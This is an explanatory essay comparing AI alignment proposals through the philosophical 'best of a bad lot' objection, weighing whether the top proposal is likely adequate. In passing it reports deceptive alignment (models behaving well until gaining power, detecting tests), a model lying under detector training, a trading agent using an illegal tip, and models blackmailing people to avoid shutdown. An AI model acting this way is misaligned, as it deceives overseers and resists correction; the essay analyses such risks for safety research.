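# Comparing AI alignment proposals when all of them might be inadequate

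## What it means to call an alignment proposal promising

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that fit people's intentions, values or norms. Depending on the case, the relevant intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. A chatbot that flatters its users with harmful falsehoods is a fairly mild case of misalignment. The more serious worry is that highly capable systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and deceive or resist the people who try to correct them.

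The alignment problem arises because developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour step by step, and this training can go wrong in more than one way. The objective that the developers specify may be a poor stand-in for what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains another way, in which the system may learn a misaligned goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and safety testing but the wrong behaviour after release.

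An alignment proposal, or agenda, is a method for making AI systems act as intended, or a research programme that aims to produce one.

### The main families of proposal

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe seven influential techniques. They fall into six families.

The most widely used family is learning from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, developers train a separate "reward model" on those judgements, and the original model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judges with an AI model that applies a written set of principles. With human judges, the method works only if they can recognise good behaviour, which gets harder as AI systems take on tasks beyond the judges' abilities.

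Three families of proposals try to extend human supervision to such tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. This approach assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces and hands them to weaker AI systems. Because the person can do more with these helpers than alone, developers train a new system to reproduce the combined ability, then repeat the process with better helpers. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will perform better than the supervision it received. The usual rationale, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, is that the strong model already has good internal representations of the task, so the supervisor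 only has to draw them out.

Interpretability-based methods try to change a model's behavior by working on its internals. Researchers might show the model material about honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Non-agentic designs try to build a capable system that has no goals to misalign. The best-known is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators, which would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the harm that an AI agent's proposed action would do and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

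These proposals are at very different stages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard part of training many of today's language models, while *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The same paper reports that debate helped the judge when the AI systems knew things the judge did not, but helped little otherwise. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still leaves to future research the "fuzzy" tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where this kind of oversight would be most useful.

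### Three claims in one word

Much discussion of alignment consists of comparing proposals, and people tend to call the one they rank highest "promising". The word can imply three claims.

Someone who calls an alignment proposal promising may mean that it is better than its rivals. Checking this requires identifying the rivals, choosing criteria and ranking the proposals. They may instead mean that the proposal deserves research, which is a claim about where people should put their time and money. The most ambitious claim is that the proposal will probably be adequate, meaning good enough to meet a stated standard of safety, at a stated level of AI capability, within the available time and budget.

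The definition has several parts because a proposal can fall short on any of them. A safe proposal can still require people to give up too much. Dung and Mai point out that AI systems at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, so a rule against building anything better would be very safe if everyone followed it. But the proposal is not viable, because more capable systems are so valuable that many people would build them anyway. A proposal can also fall short as capabilities increase. Bengio, Clare and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, so a method's success with this year's models may be little evidence that it will work for later ones. Timing matters too, because a method that arrives years after dangerous systems do protects nobody in the meantime.

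One of the three claims can be true of a proposal when another is false. If five proposals would all fail on the systems that matter, but one would fail a little later than the rest, that one is the best but still inadequate. A proposal that costs little to research and has a one-in-twenty chance of working may well deserve research, given what is at stake, even though it will probably fail. And if two proposals would both work, the worse one is adequate without being the best.

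### How "safer" turns into "safe"

Scientist AI shows how easily an argument that a proposal is better than the alternatives can sound like an argument that it is adequate. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of AI agents that plan and pursue goals, and see a need for "safer, yet still useful, alternatives to the current agency-driven trajectory". In the next sentence they move from this comparison to an absolute claim, proposing a system that is "trustworthy and safe by design". They then return to the comparison, closing with the hope that readers will favour "this safer path". A reader who accepts that a system without goals would be less dangerous than an agent with goals could easily finish the abstract believing that the system would be safe.

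The paper gives three reasons for calling the system safe that don't rely on its being safer than AI agents. The training objective does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. Users can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist, so it cannot make its own forecasts come true. The objective also has a single best solution, which training should approach more closely as computing power grows. Whether the system should be called safe depends on how good these reasons are, whatever the faults of AI agents.

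Press coverage widens the gap. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports Bengio's argument that a Scientist AI would be "far less prone to manipulation, hidden agendas, or strategic deception", but the headline omits the comparison. In the interview, Bengio says he is "very confident" that it is possible to build AI systems without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that it can be done in a reasonable number of years. This is a much stronger claim than that his approach beats the alternatives, but weaker than a claim to have found a fix. He acknowledges that his view is not common among researchers who focus on catastrophic risk.

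By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues directly for the safety of the predictor at the core of Scientist AI. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would cause a harmful event with a probability above a set threshold. The argument is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, so dangerous predictors should be very rare among those that training could produce. Since training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, nothing pushes the process towards those rare cases. Under assumptions that make both points precise, the paper proves that training has a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor.

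This argument mentions no rival proposals. One can doubt its assumptions, but those doubts would be the same if Scientist AI had no competitors.

The result also falls short of showing that the proposal is adequate. The proof covers hidden goals in the predictor but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The paper states requirements for the step that turns raw text into training data but does not yet supply an algorithm for it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the approach, describes the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It adds that the work does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. Introducing an interview with Bengio from April 2026, the podcast host Robert Wiblin mentions critics who think that the approach would be less solid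 in practice, and that frontier AI is advancing so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

### Inference to the best explanation

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar step. Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than the available rivals. People reason this way all the time, often successfully. In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Newton might have been wrong, but his theory had worked so well for so long that John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently preferred another explanation, that an unseen eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers found Neptune soon afterwards.

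The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook version of the rule: given some evidence and a set of candidate explanations, infer that the candidate which best explains the evidence is true. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the candidates are only the ones people have thought of, so the best of them may be "the best of a bad lot". A lot is bad if none of its hypotheses is true, in which case even the best one is false.

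Van Fraassen's objection is that the truth may well lie outside the set of explanations being compared, not that it probably does. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he wrote with three co-authors in reply to a critic, stresses this point and adds that anyone who relies on the inference owes a reason for thinking otherwise. The paper also notes that the textbook rule omits a premise, namely that none of the explanations people failed to think of is as good as the best one they have. Without that premise, the rule concludes that a hypothesis is true only because it beats the others on the list.

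Finnur Dellsén illustrates the problem in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* with an example adapted from van Fraassen. You hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You don't think of a mouse, but you come up with three other explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank on you, you are hallucinating and losing your memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life and is roaming your walls. The prank is the best of these explanations, so under the rule, you should believe it.

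A prank is a better explanation than living cheese, and comparing the same three hypotheses more carefully would still put it first. But the list leaves out the correct explanation. To discover that, you would have to think of a new hypothesis or examine the prank hypothesis by itself, perhaps by asking who could have got into the house and why they would bother.

Dellsén grants that it would be strange not to think of a mouse. The example is persuasive because every reader knows about mice and can see what the list of explanations lacks. People in a real inquiry can't see what their own list lacks, but they can still make sensible use of the best explanation on it. In *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, Dellsén treats the most probable available explanation as a working hypothesis for further investigation, which is close to saying that it deserves research.

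Van Fraassen's objection concerns explanations, so applying it to alignment proposals is an argument by analogy. Two differences between the cases favour the optimist. Several alignment methods could all be adequate, whereas competing explanations exclude one another. Research can also improve a proposal, but it can't make a false hypothesis true. A third difference favours the pessimist. An event that has happened has a true explanation, whether or not anyone has thought of it, but there may be no adequate method for aligning very capable AI with the time and resources available. If all the current proposals are inadequate, that could be because nobody has thought of an adequate one yet or because none exists.

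Ranking alignment proposals doesn't by itself justify confidence in the winner, which is the gap that van Fraassen found. A sound comparison of debate, amplification, Scientist AI and the rest shows which is the best of those proposed, but we need a further reason to think that it is likely to work.

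## Why the best proposal may still be likely to fail

Van Fraassen's objection in *Laws and Symmetry* starts from the claim that believing something requires at least thinking it more likely true than not. So anyone who believes the best hypothesis in a set must already think that the set more likely than not contains the truth.

If the best hypothesis is true, then the set contains a truth, so the hypothesis can't be more probable than the claim that the set contains a truth. If that claim has a probability of 0.4, no hypothesis in the set can have a probability above 0.4, however far ahead of its rivals it is. Even when the set probably contains a truth, the best hypothesis may be improbable. A detective who is 90 per cent sure that the murderer is one of six suspects may still give the leading suspect only a 30 per cent chance of being guilty.

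The same inequality applies to alignment proposals, because it holds whenever one event implies another. If the top proposal is adequate, then at least one proposal is adequate, so the probability that the top proposal is adequate can't exceed the probability that at least one is. Ranking the proposals doesn't determine the probability that any of them is adequate.

Some critics respond to a stronger claim than van Fraassen's condition. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, takes van Fraassen to hold that the truth is always more likely to be among the hypotheses nobody has formulated. Shaffer replies that this confuses two standards of rationality. An ideal reasoner knows every possible hypothesis, while an ordinary reasoner does nothing irrational in accepting the likeliest of the available ones. But ordinary reasoners can meet van Fraassen's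 condition, which only requires them to consider the best hypothesis no more likely to be true than the lot is to contain the truth. Someone who gives the lot a 0.4 chance of containing the truth and its best member a 0.6 chance of being true has made a mistake, whatever hypotheses they have failed to think of.

### Four proposals

Suppose researchers estimate that four proposals have chances of 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 of being adequate. The chance that at least one is adequate depends on how much their successes overlap. If the other three would work only in cases where the most promising one also works, the chance is 0.20. If no two could both be adequate, the chances add up to 0.45. If the four succeed or fail independently, the chance is about 0.38, which is 1 − (0.80 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.95). Proposals that rest on the same assumptions tend to fail together, which brings the chance closer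 to 0.20.

Even at 0.45, all four proposals are more likely to fail than succeed. The best one is well ahead of the second best, but it still has a four in five chance of failing.

Suppose the researchers then discover an obstacle that divides the odds of all four proposals by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4.) The leader's odds drop to 1 to 40, a chance of about 0.02. Good news that multiplied all the original odds by ten would instead raise the leader's chance to 0.71.

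| Proposal | Original chance | Odds divided by ten | Odds multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| At least one, if independent | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The proposals rank A, B, C, D in every column, so the ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether A is nearly hopeless or a fairly good bet. Knowing the margins wouldn't help, because A's odds are about 1.8 times B's in all three columns. Comparing the proposals more carefully would make the ranking more reliable, but it wouldn't help anyone work out which column applies.

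### How plans differ from theories

Any number of the four plans could work, including none, so their chances of success don't have to add up to 1. In the right-hand column, they add up to 2.1. If the four were theories that excluded one another, their chances could add up to at most 1, and would add up to exactly 1 if the list were exhaustive, because one of them would then have to be true.

Because of this difference, one of van Fraassen's more aggressive arguments doesn't apply to plans. Many theories, most of them never formulated, explain the evidence at least as well as the best one available. They make conflicting claims beyond the evidence, so most must be false, and if nothing else sets our theory apart, it is probably false too. Van Fraassen thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, but he holds that it still counts against inference to the best explanation on that rule's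 own terms. A thousand unconceived alignment methods, however, could all be adequate, and their existence wouldn't lower the chances that debate or Scientist AI would work. Only the weaker objection, that the best available option may be bad, applies to plans as well as theories.

A list of plans may contain none that would work, even if it includes "some plan nobody has thought of", because a workable plan may not exist. With theories, adding the catch-all "something nobody has thought of" makes the list exhaustive, so some entry must be true.

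Van Fraassen imagines a princess who must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one. Her choice shows that she thought her door at least as likely as an average door to be the safe one. If there might be a tiger behind every door, her choice doesn't show even that. He is answering people who say that we must believe the best available theory because we have to choose one. Having to act on the best option, he argues, can't force anyone to believe that it is a good one. His reply matters more for plans than for theories, because people under pressure do have to act on plans. A developer who adopts the best available safety method may be acting sensibly, but the decision is no evidence that the method will work.

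Unlike a theory, a plan can also fail because it takes too long or costs too much. Suppose one proposal has a 0.6 chance of working if researchers get ten years to develop it, and no chance otherwise. Another has a 0.35 chance and needs only two years, which they are sure to have. If researchers have an even chance of getting ten years, the slower proposal's overall chance is 0.3, so the faster one is better. If they were certain to get ten years, the slower one would be better. So two people can agree entirely about the technical merits and still disagree about which proposal is best if they expect different amounts of time.

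Estimates of a plan's chances are ambiguous because researchers can repair the plan. An estimate of 0.20 for Scientist AI could be the probability that the design works as its proponents have described it, with the algorithm for preparing its training data still missing, or the probability that whatever the research programme eventually produces will work. The second will usually be higher, and it is the one that matters for most decisions. Someone who is confident in a proposal because its flaws look fixable is partly relying on ideas nobody has had yet, and needs a reason to expect them.

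### Three kinds of bad lot

The known plans may all be inadequate because people have overlooked one that would work, in which case a wider search would help. If no adequate plan exists, more searching won't help, and the remaining question is whether to build the AI systems at all.

The plans may also work only up to some level of capability. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a forum post, responds to the optimistic argument that each generation of controllable AI systems can help people control the next, so the process can continue to very high levels of capability. The post predicts that shaping AI systems with rewards will be easy below a certain level but raises concerns about what happens above it, on the grounds that designing and overseeing a superhuman system takes another superhuman system.

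Both sides can accept all the evidence from today's models, since they disagree about systems that don't exist yet. The optimists' plan also requires every handover from one generation to the next to succeed. If each has a 0.95 probability of success, independently of the others, the probability that all succeed is about 0.60 for ten handovers and 0.21 for thirty. The real probability for each handover could rise over successive generations as the helpers improve, or fall as the systems get harder to check.

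A capability ceiling means the same four proposals can be a good lot for next year's models and a bad one for their successors. Before the dangerous systems arrive, all three kinds of lot look much the same, because each is a list of proposals that nobody has shown to work on those systems, so telling the kinds apart requires an argument about what is possible.

### Could alignment be impossible?

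Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that even the best alignment proposal is likely to fail. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and explained it plainly in a 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

Arvan argues that a language model could be following any of infinitely many functions, or rules for turning inputs into outputs, because people can put it in an endless variety of situations. Researchers only ever see a small part of its behaviour, and many functions that agree on that part differ elsewhere. Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Until that moment, all the evidence fits both rules. That date has passed, but a rule with a later date fits the evidence just as well.

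Arvan thinks that looking inside the model can't solve the problem, because researchers would still be extrapolating from the conditions in which they studied it, and nobody has studied a model that really holds power over humanity. Giving the model better goals wouldn't help either, since it might have learned a misaligned interpretation of them.

So far this is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised about all reasoning from experience. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, but each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Finite evidence never strictly excludes such odd hypotheses. This applies to bridges and vaccines as well as language models, yet people still have good reason to trust some bridges. To reach a conclusion about AI in particular, Arvan also needs a counting argument.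 He argues that for any aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it equally well, so misalignment is always far more likely.

Belrose and Pope (2024) give the best reply to this step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, though they were answering the researcher Joe Carlsmith. He had argued that AI systems might pretend to be aligned in order to gain power, partly because so many different goals would lead a system to pretend. Belrose and Pope point out that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks never learn anything general.

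Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function could give any of 19,999 answers to each. The network trains on 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is about 430 million digits long, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network almost certainly wouldn't learn to add. In practice, networks trained like this do get new problems right.

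Networks can represent the bad functions, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain this either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on the new data, while ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of the new data right. Training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, and counting the functions doesn't reveal which.

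The result of a counting argument also depends on how one counts the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, another forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on whether "random" means picking two points on the edge, a point along a radius or a midpoint anywhere inside. The author adds in the comments that hardly any of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it isn't very hard to create a selection process that does. The author still thinks that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems.

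That seems about right, and it is more cautious than Belrose and Pope, who conclude that there is very little reason to worry about scheming. The addition example can't support their conclusion, because it only shows a network doing well on new problems of the same kind as those it trained on. A model that behaved well until it held real power would also pass every test of that kind. Goldstein's networks show that training readily finds bad functions when something rewards them. Arvan's proof doesn't settle whether ordinary training contains any such reward.

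Arvan's own remedy is also hard to reconcile with the argument. He suggests that people can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only in the way they get it from one another, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But an AI system that has responded to deterrence so far might be following a rule to respond only until next March. If observed behaviour can never support a prediction, it can't support the prediction that deterrence will keep working.

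More limited results are easier to defend. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't verify the alignment of a model that can detect them, because a misaligned model may behave exactly like an aligned one whenever it detects a test. The tests still narrow the possibilities to a class of models that behave alike under testing, and the paper makes no claims about what researchers could learn from a model's internals.

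Another limit is a theorem of computer science that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's outputs will always meet a given requirement. But programmers often prove things about particular programs that they wrote with the proof in mind, so AI developers could in principle use only designs that allow a proof. Nobody knows whether any such design would produce a very capable AI system.

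An argument can also give us reason to think alignment is less likely without claiming to rule it out. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne challenge the idea that humanity will survive extremely powerful AI by aligning it, partly on the grounds that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* (2025) that they haven't substantiated the claim that such systems will come into destructive conflict with people. In the four-proposal example, they are arguing about which column we are in. If Cappelen and his colleagues are right, every proposal is less likely to work, and we couldn't find out whether they are right by comparing debate with iterated amplification.

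### The argument from history

Van Fraassen's objection needs no historical evidence. The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) goes further, using the history of science to argue that scientists' lists of theories often lack serious rivals. Scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when the evidence supported another equally well, one that nobody had yet thought of and that later scientists came to accept. Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives to their own fundamental theories. Dellsén treats this "problem of unconceived alternatives" as related to van Fraassen's objection but separate, because it rests on an induction from past cases.

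A similar induction about alignment would need past cases in which researchers listed methods for aligning some kind of AI system, chose the best, and eventually learned whether any method on the list was adequate. No such cases exist for the systems that worry people most, because nobody has built those systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works well enough for companies to sell chatbots, but its critics expect it to fail at a different task.

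We could learn a lot from a few finished cases, so the youth of the field is less of an obstacle than it looks. Suppose we think it equally likely that researchers' lists contain an adequate method 70 per cent of the time or only 20 per cent. Those odds would stay even without any finished cases, but three independent cases in which the whole list failed would shift them to about 19 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

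The short history of alignment shows that earlier lists of proposals were incomplete. A list from 2018, when debate and iterated amplification were new, would have lacked both weak-to-strong generalization and Scientist AI. This is a weaker finding than Stanford's, because in his cases scientists later accepted the missing theory on the evidence. Nobody has shown that the newer alignment proposals are adequate, so the record supports the claim that researchers haven't thought of everything, but not that they have missed something that works. The record is also mildly encouraging, since adding a proposal to a list can't lower the chance that the list contains an adequate one.

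If we estimate the chance of success from finished cases in other fields, the answer depends on which fields we choose. Many people thought heavier-than-air flight was hopeless until engineers managed it. The mathematician David Hilbert was confident that mathematics could be proved free of contradiction using only the most elementary methods, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel published theorems that, on the usual reading, show it can't be. To know which of these cases alignment resembles, we would already need to know a good deal about whether it can be solved.

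## Are researchers likely to have thought of a proposal that works?

History gives little guidance on whether researchers have thought of an adequate alignment method, so anyone confident in the leading proposal needs some other reason to believe they have. Van Fraassen discusses one possible reason, which he calls "privilege", the claim that people are naturally disposed to come up with the right range of hypotheses.

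One defence of privilege is that humans have thrived, so evolution must have suited our minds to the world well enough for our guesses to be good. Van Fraassen replies that natural selection only preserves what has already worked. The moths of industrial England turned dark because the light ones were easier prey, not because moths began to have more dark offspring. Likewise, the traits that helped our ancestors don't make our new theories more likely to be true. He takes another defence from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, that a God who made people in his own image would have made them good at finding the truth. Van Fraassen answers that such a God might have equipped us to tell love from lust without equipping us to speculate about quarks.

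Even if one of these defences worked, it would be too general to help with alignment. As Davey points out in *There Are No Bad Lots*, knowing that inquirers' lists usually contain the truth helps with a particular inquiry only if that inquiry is typical. Aligning systems more capable than their designers would be a new kind of task, so anyone who thinks the existing proposals include a good one needs evidence about alignment itself. Van Fraassen's argument is aimed at inborn inclinations and leaves open whether experience could show that a group of experts understands its subject.

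### Comparing a proposal with its own failure

Peter Lipton, an influential defender of inference to the best explanation, gave two arguments that the bad-lot objection fails. One is that we can always compare a hypothesis with its negation. Exactly one of the two must be true, so a list containing both can't be a bad lot. If we judge the hypothesis better than its negation, we have learned something about the hypothesis itself and not just how it compares with a few rivals.

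Dellsén answers with an example from Jonathan Weisberg. You come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A break-in would explain all this, while "there was no break-in" explains none of it, because it only rules out one explanation. The break-in therefore wins automatically if we compare the two as explanations. But "a poltergeist did it" would beat "no poltergeist did it" just as easily, so winning such a comparison is no evidence that an explanation is true.

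Lipton saw the difficulty and suggested comparing "break-in" and "no break-in" indirectly. If a rival that rules out a break-in explains the scene better than "break-in" does, then "no break-in" must also rank above "break-in", because the rival entails it. If a more specific version, such as "someone broke in at noon", ranks above "no break-in", then "break-in" must too, because the specific version entails it.

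Dellsén finds that neither route helps. If we find a better rival, the break-in was never the best explanation, and the rival might itself be the best of a bad lot. Comparing "someone broke in at noon" with "no break-in" is no easier than the original comparison, because "no break-in" still explains nothing. The philosophers K. Brad Wray and Kareem Khalifa also rejected Lipton's argument, though Dellsén thinks they misread it.

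Lipton wasn't writing about AI, but part of his idea works better for plans than for theories. A plan doesn't have to explain anything, so we can sensibly ask whether a proposal such as debate is more likely to be adequate than inadequate. To answer, we would identify debate's assumptions and estimate how likely they are to hold for the systems in question. Lipton's indirect route can't be used here because it requires rivals that exclude one another, and alignment proposals don't.

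### What a good ranker has to know

Lipton's other argument starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists are good at telling which of the available theories is best. Lipton replies that they couldn't be if their background theories were badly wrong, because false background theories "would skew the ranking". Scientists have those background theories because earlier scientists thought of them and ranked them top. So if the background theories are roughly true, earlier scientists must have had roughly true theories among those they considered. Anyone who admits that scientists rank theories reliably therefore has to admit that they tend to think of good ones.

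Dellsén doubts that a critic of inference to the best explanation has to accept this account of where background theories come from. But his main objection is that "reliable ranker" can mean either someone who usually ranks theories with more evidence higher or someone who usually ranks theories closer to the truth higher.

Lipton's argument seems convincing only if we switch between two meanings of "reliable" halfway through. Van Fraassen can agree that scientists are reliable rankers in the sense that they follow the evidence, but evidence can mislead, so people can follow it faithfully while holding radically false background theories. In the early twentieth century, for example, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because continents didn't seem able to move as fast as his theory required. Geologists who followed that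 evidence were wrong, and the balance shifted only in the 1950s and 1960s, when new instruments produced evidence from the ocean floor. Rankers who are reliable in the sense that they track the truth probably do need roughly true background theories, but van Fraassen has no reason to grant that scientists are reliable in that sense.

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, notes that scientists usually choose between two or three serious hypotheses, so they would often rank the truest one first by chance. Iranzo also points out that a nearly perfect ranking can be disastrous. Someone who ranks four hypotheses correctly except for swapping the top two will accept the wrong hypothesis, which may be much worse than the right one.

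Stathis Psillos, another defender of the inference, argues that background knowledge improves the list before scientists rank it, because they only consider hypotheses that fit what they already know. When Augustin Fresnel studied polarised light, he chose between two accounts of how light waves travel, since the wave theory had already displaced the particle theory. Iranzo replies that scientists chose their background theories from earlier lists, and we can ask whether each of those lists was any good. Background knowledge can also exclude the right answer. Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in discrete quanta conflicted with the wave theory that had guided Fresnel.

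In alignment, too, a ranker can be reliable in one sense but not the other. Suppose one method beats another on every test researchers can run on this year's models. The evidence supports ranking it higher. Whether it would also be better for a much more capable system depends on whether certain background beliefs are true, for example that people can tell a good output from a bad one, or that a model can't tell a test from real use. A method that relies heavily on human judges might do best while the judges understand the work but worst once they no longer do.

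In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, explains that much of current practice depends on researchers reading models' outputs, which they do to create training data, check for misbehaviour and measure progress. When they can no longer understand those outputs, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't really know why.

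In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave a similar reason for automating work on failures such as deception and jailbreaks, where people can measure success with public benchmarks. They noted that on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors through. People's rankings of methods are most trustworthy when they can check the results, which they can't do when overseeing superhuman systems.

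Some version of Lipton's argument might still be useful. Researchers could rank several methods on one generation of models, predict the order for the next generation, and check the prediction. With only two methods, random guessing would get the order right three times in a row one time in eight, so they would need a fairly long record. A long run of successes would be evidence that their background beliefs carry over from one generation to the next, at least until the systems changed in a way the record didn't cover.

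### Is it the list's fault?

Jonah Schupbach thinks van Fraassen blames the inference for faults in its inputs. Even a valid argument can lead to a false conclusion if a premise is false. "If it is Tuesday, the shop is open; it is Tuesday; so the shop is open" is valid, but it will mislead anyone who has the wrong day. Schupbach thinks we should judge an inference only by whether it preserves the quality of its inputs.

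Dellsén replies that the hypotheses on the list aren't premises. In the example of the missing cheese, the premises are that you heard scratching and that a prank is the best of the three explanations you thought of. Both are true, but the conclusion that someone is playing a prank on you is still improbable. In the shop argument, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

Schupbach sometimes seems to want a more lenient test, which judges the inference on the assumption that at least one hypothesis on the list is true. Dellsén shows that this test allows bad reasoning. Suppose someone proposes ten hypotheses and the evidence refutes nine. If we assume that one of the ten is true, it must be the tenth. But without that assumption, accepting the tenth means trusting someone whose other nine hypotheses were wrong. The lenient test also assumes what van Fraassen asks people to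 justify.

Shaffer thinks the objection assumes that, in every case, the truth is probably not on the list. Even if that reading is wrong, he replies, we only ever accept the best available hypothesis provisionally, and a reasonable person gives it up when a better one appears. He considers this a trivial concession because everyone already knows it about inductive reasoning.

Having only inadequate options may be a trivial problem in science, where people can usually withdraw a mistaken theory without much harm. Withdrawing a mistaken alignment method may be much harder if a powerful AI system is already acting on the wrong goals. Much of the debate among alignment researchers since late 2025 has been about how much harder it would be.

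### Will current methods be enough?

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article about the dispute, describes how much some researchers' views have changed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

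Neither uses van Fraassen's vocabulary, but Garriga-Alonso is making a claim of privilege, namely that people already have methods that will probably work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he supports this claim with evidence from language models. He argues that models learn what people consider good and bad from the human text used in pretraining, their initial training, and that fairly light further training is enough to push them towards the good.

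In one experiment Garriga-Alonso cites, a trading agent built on ChatGPT came under pressure from its managers and traded on an illegal tip. The rate of misbehaviour was close to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and close to 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent had been trying to do what its managers wanted. In another study, researchers penalised a model whenever a detector reading its internal activity caught it lying. The rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent, and the model didn't learn to fool the detector.

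An obvious objection is that current models behave well because they are too weak to try anything worse. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide plans to do so, and that nobody has seen plans to take over the world in their written reasoning. This is a good argument against today's models having secret ambitions, but it doesn't cover ambitions that later training might create.

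Leike accepts much of the good news. He reports that after simple changes to training, one kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from September 2025 on. This misbehaviour included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. But in January 2026 he still described alignment as "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models were doing.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from an internal company document in late 2025. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he is worried because developers haven't yet run into the main reasons to expect alignment to be hard. When a system is smarter than its overseers, they can't reliably tell whether its work was good, so they can't correct it by trial and error.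 The misaligned behaviour researchers have found so far was also easy to find, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved in scenarios researchers had made up.

In an argument about simplicity, van Fraassen imagines a frog that can see small things only when they move. The frog's success at catching flies doesn't indicate how many other creatures are sitting still and watching it. Researchers who correct every misalignment they can see may be in the same position, and they can't tell from the success of their corrections whether they are.

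Hubinger's estimates suggest that the encouraging evidence is more reassuring about pretraining than about extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10 per cent chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment, and a 20–25 per cent chance that long-task training would, because it rewards a system for acquiring resources and influence. He has since lowered his estimate for pretraining to 1–5 per cent. He still considers long-task training the greatest concern, since developers had done little of it when he wrote.

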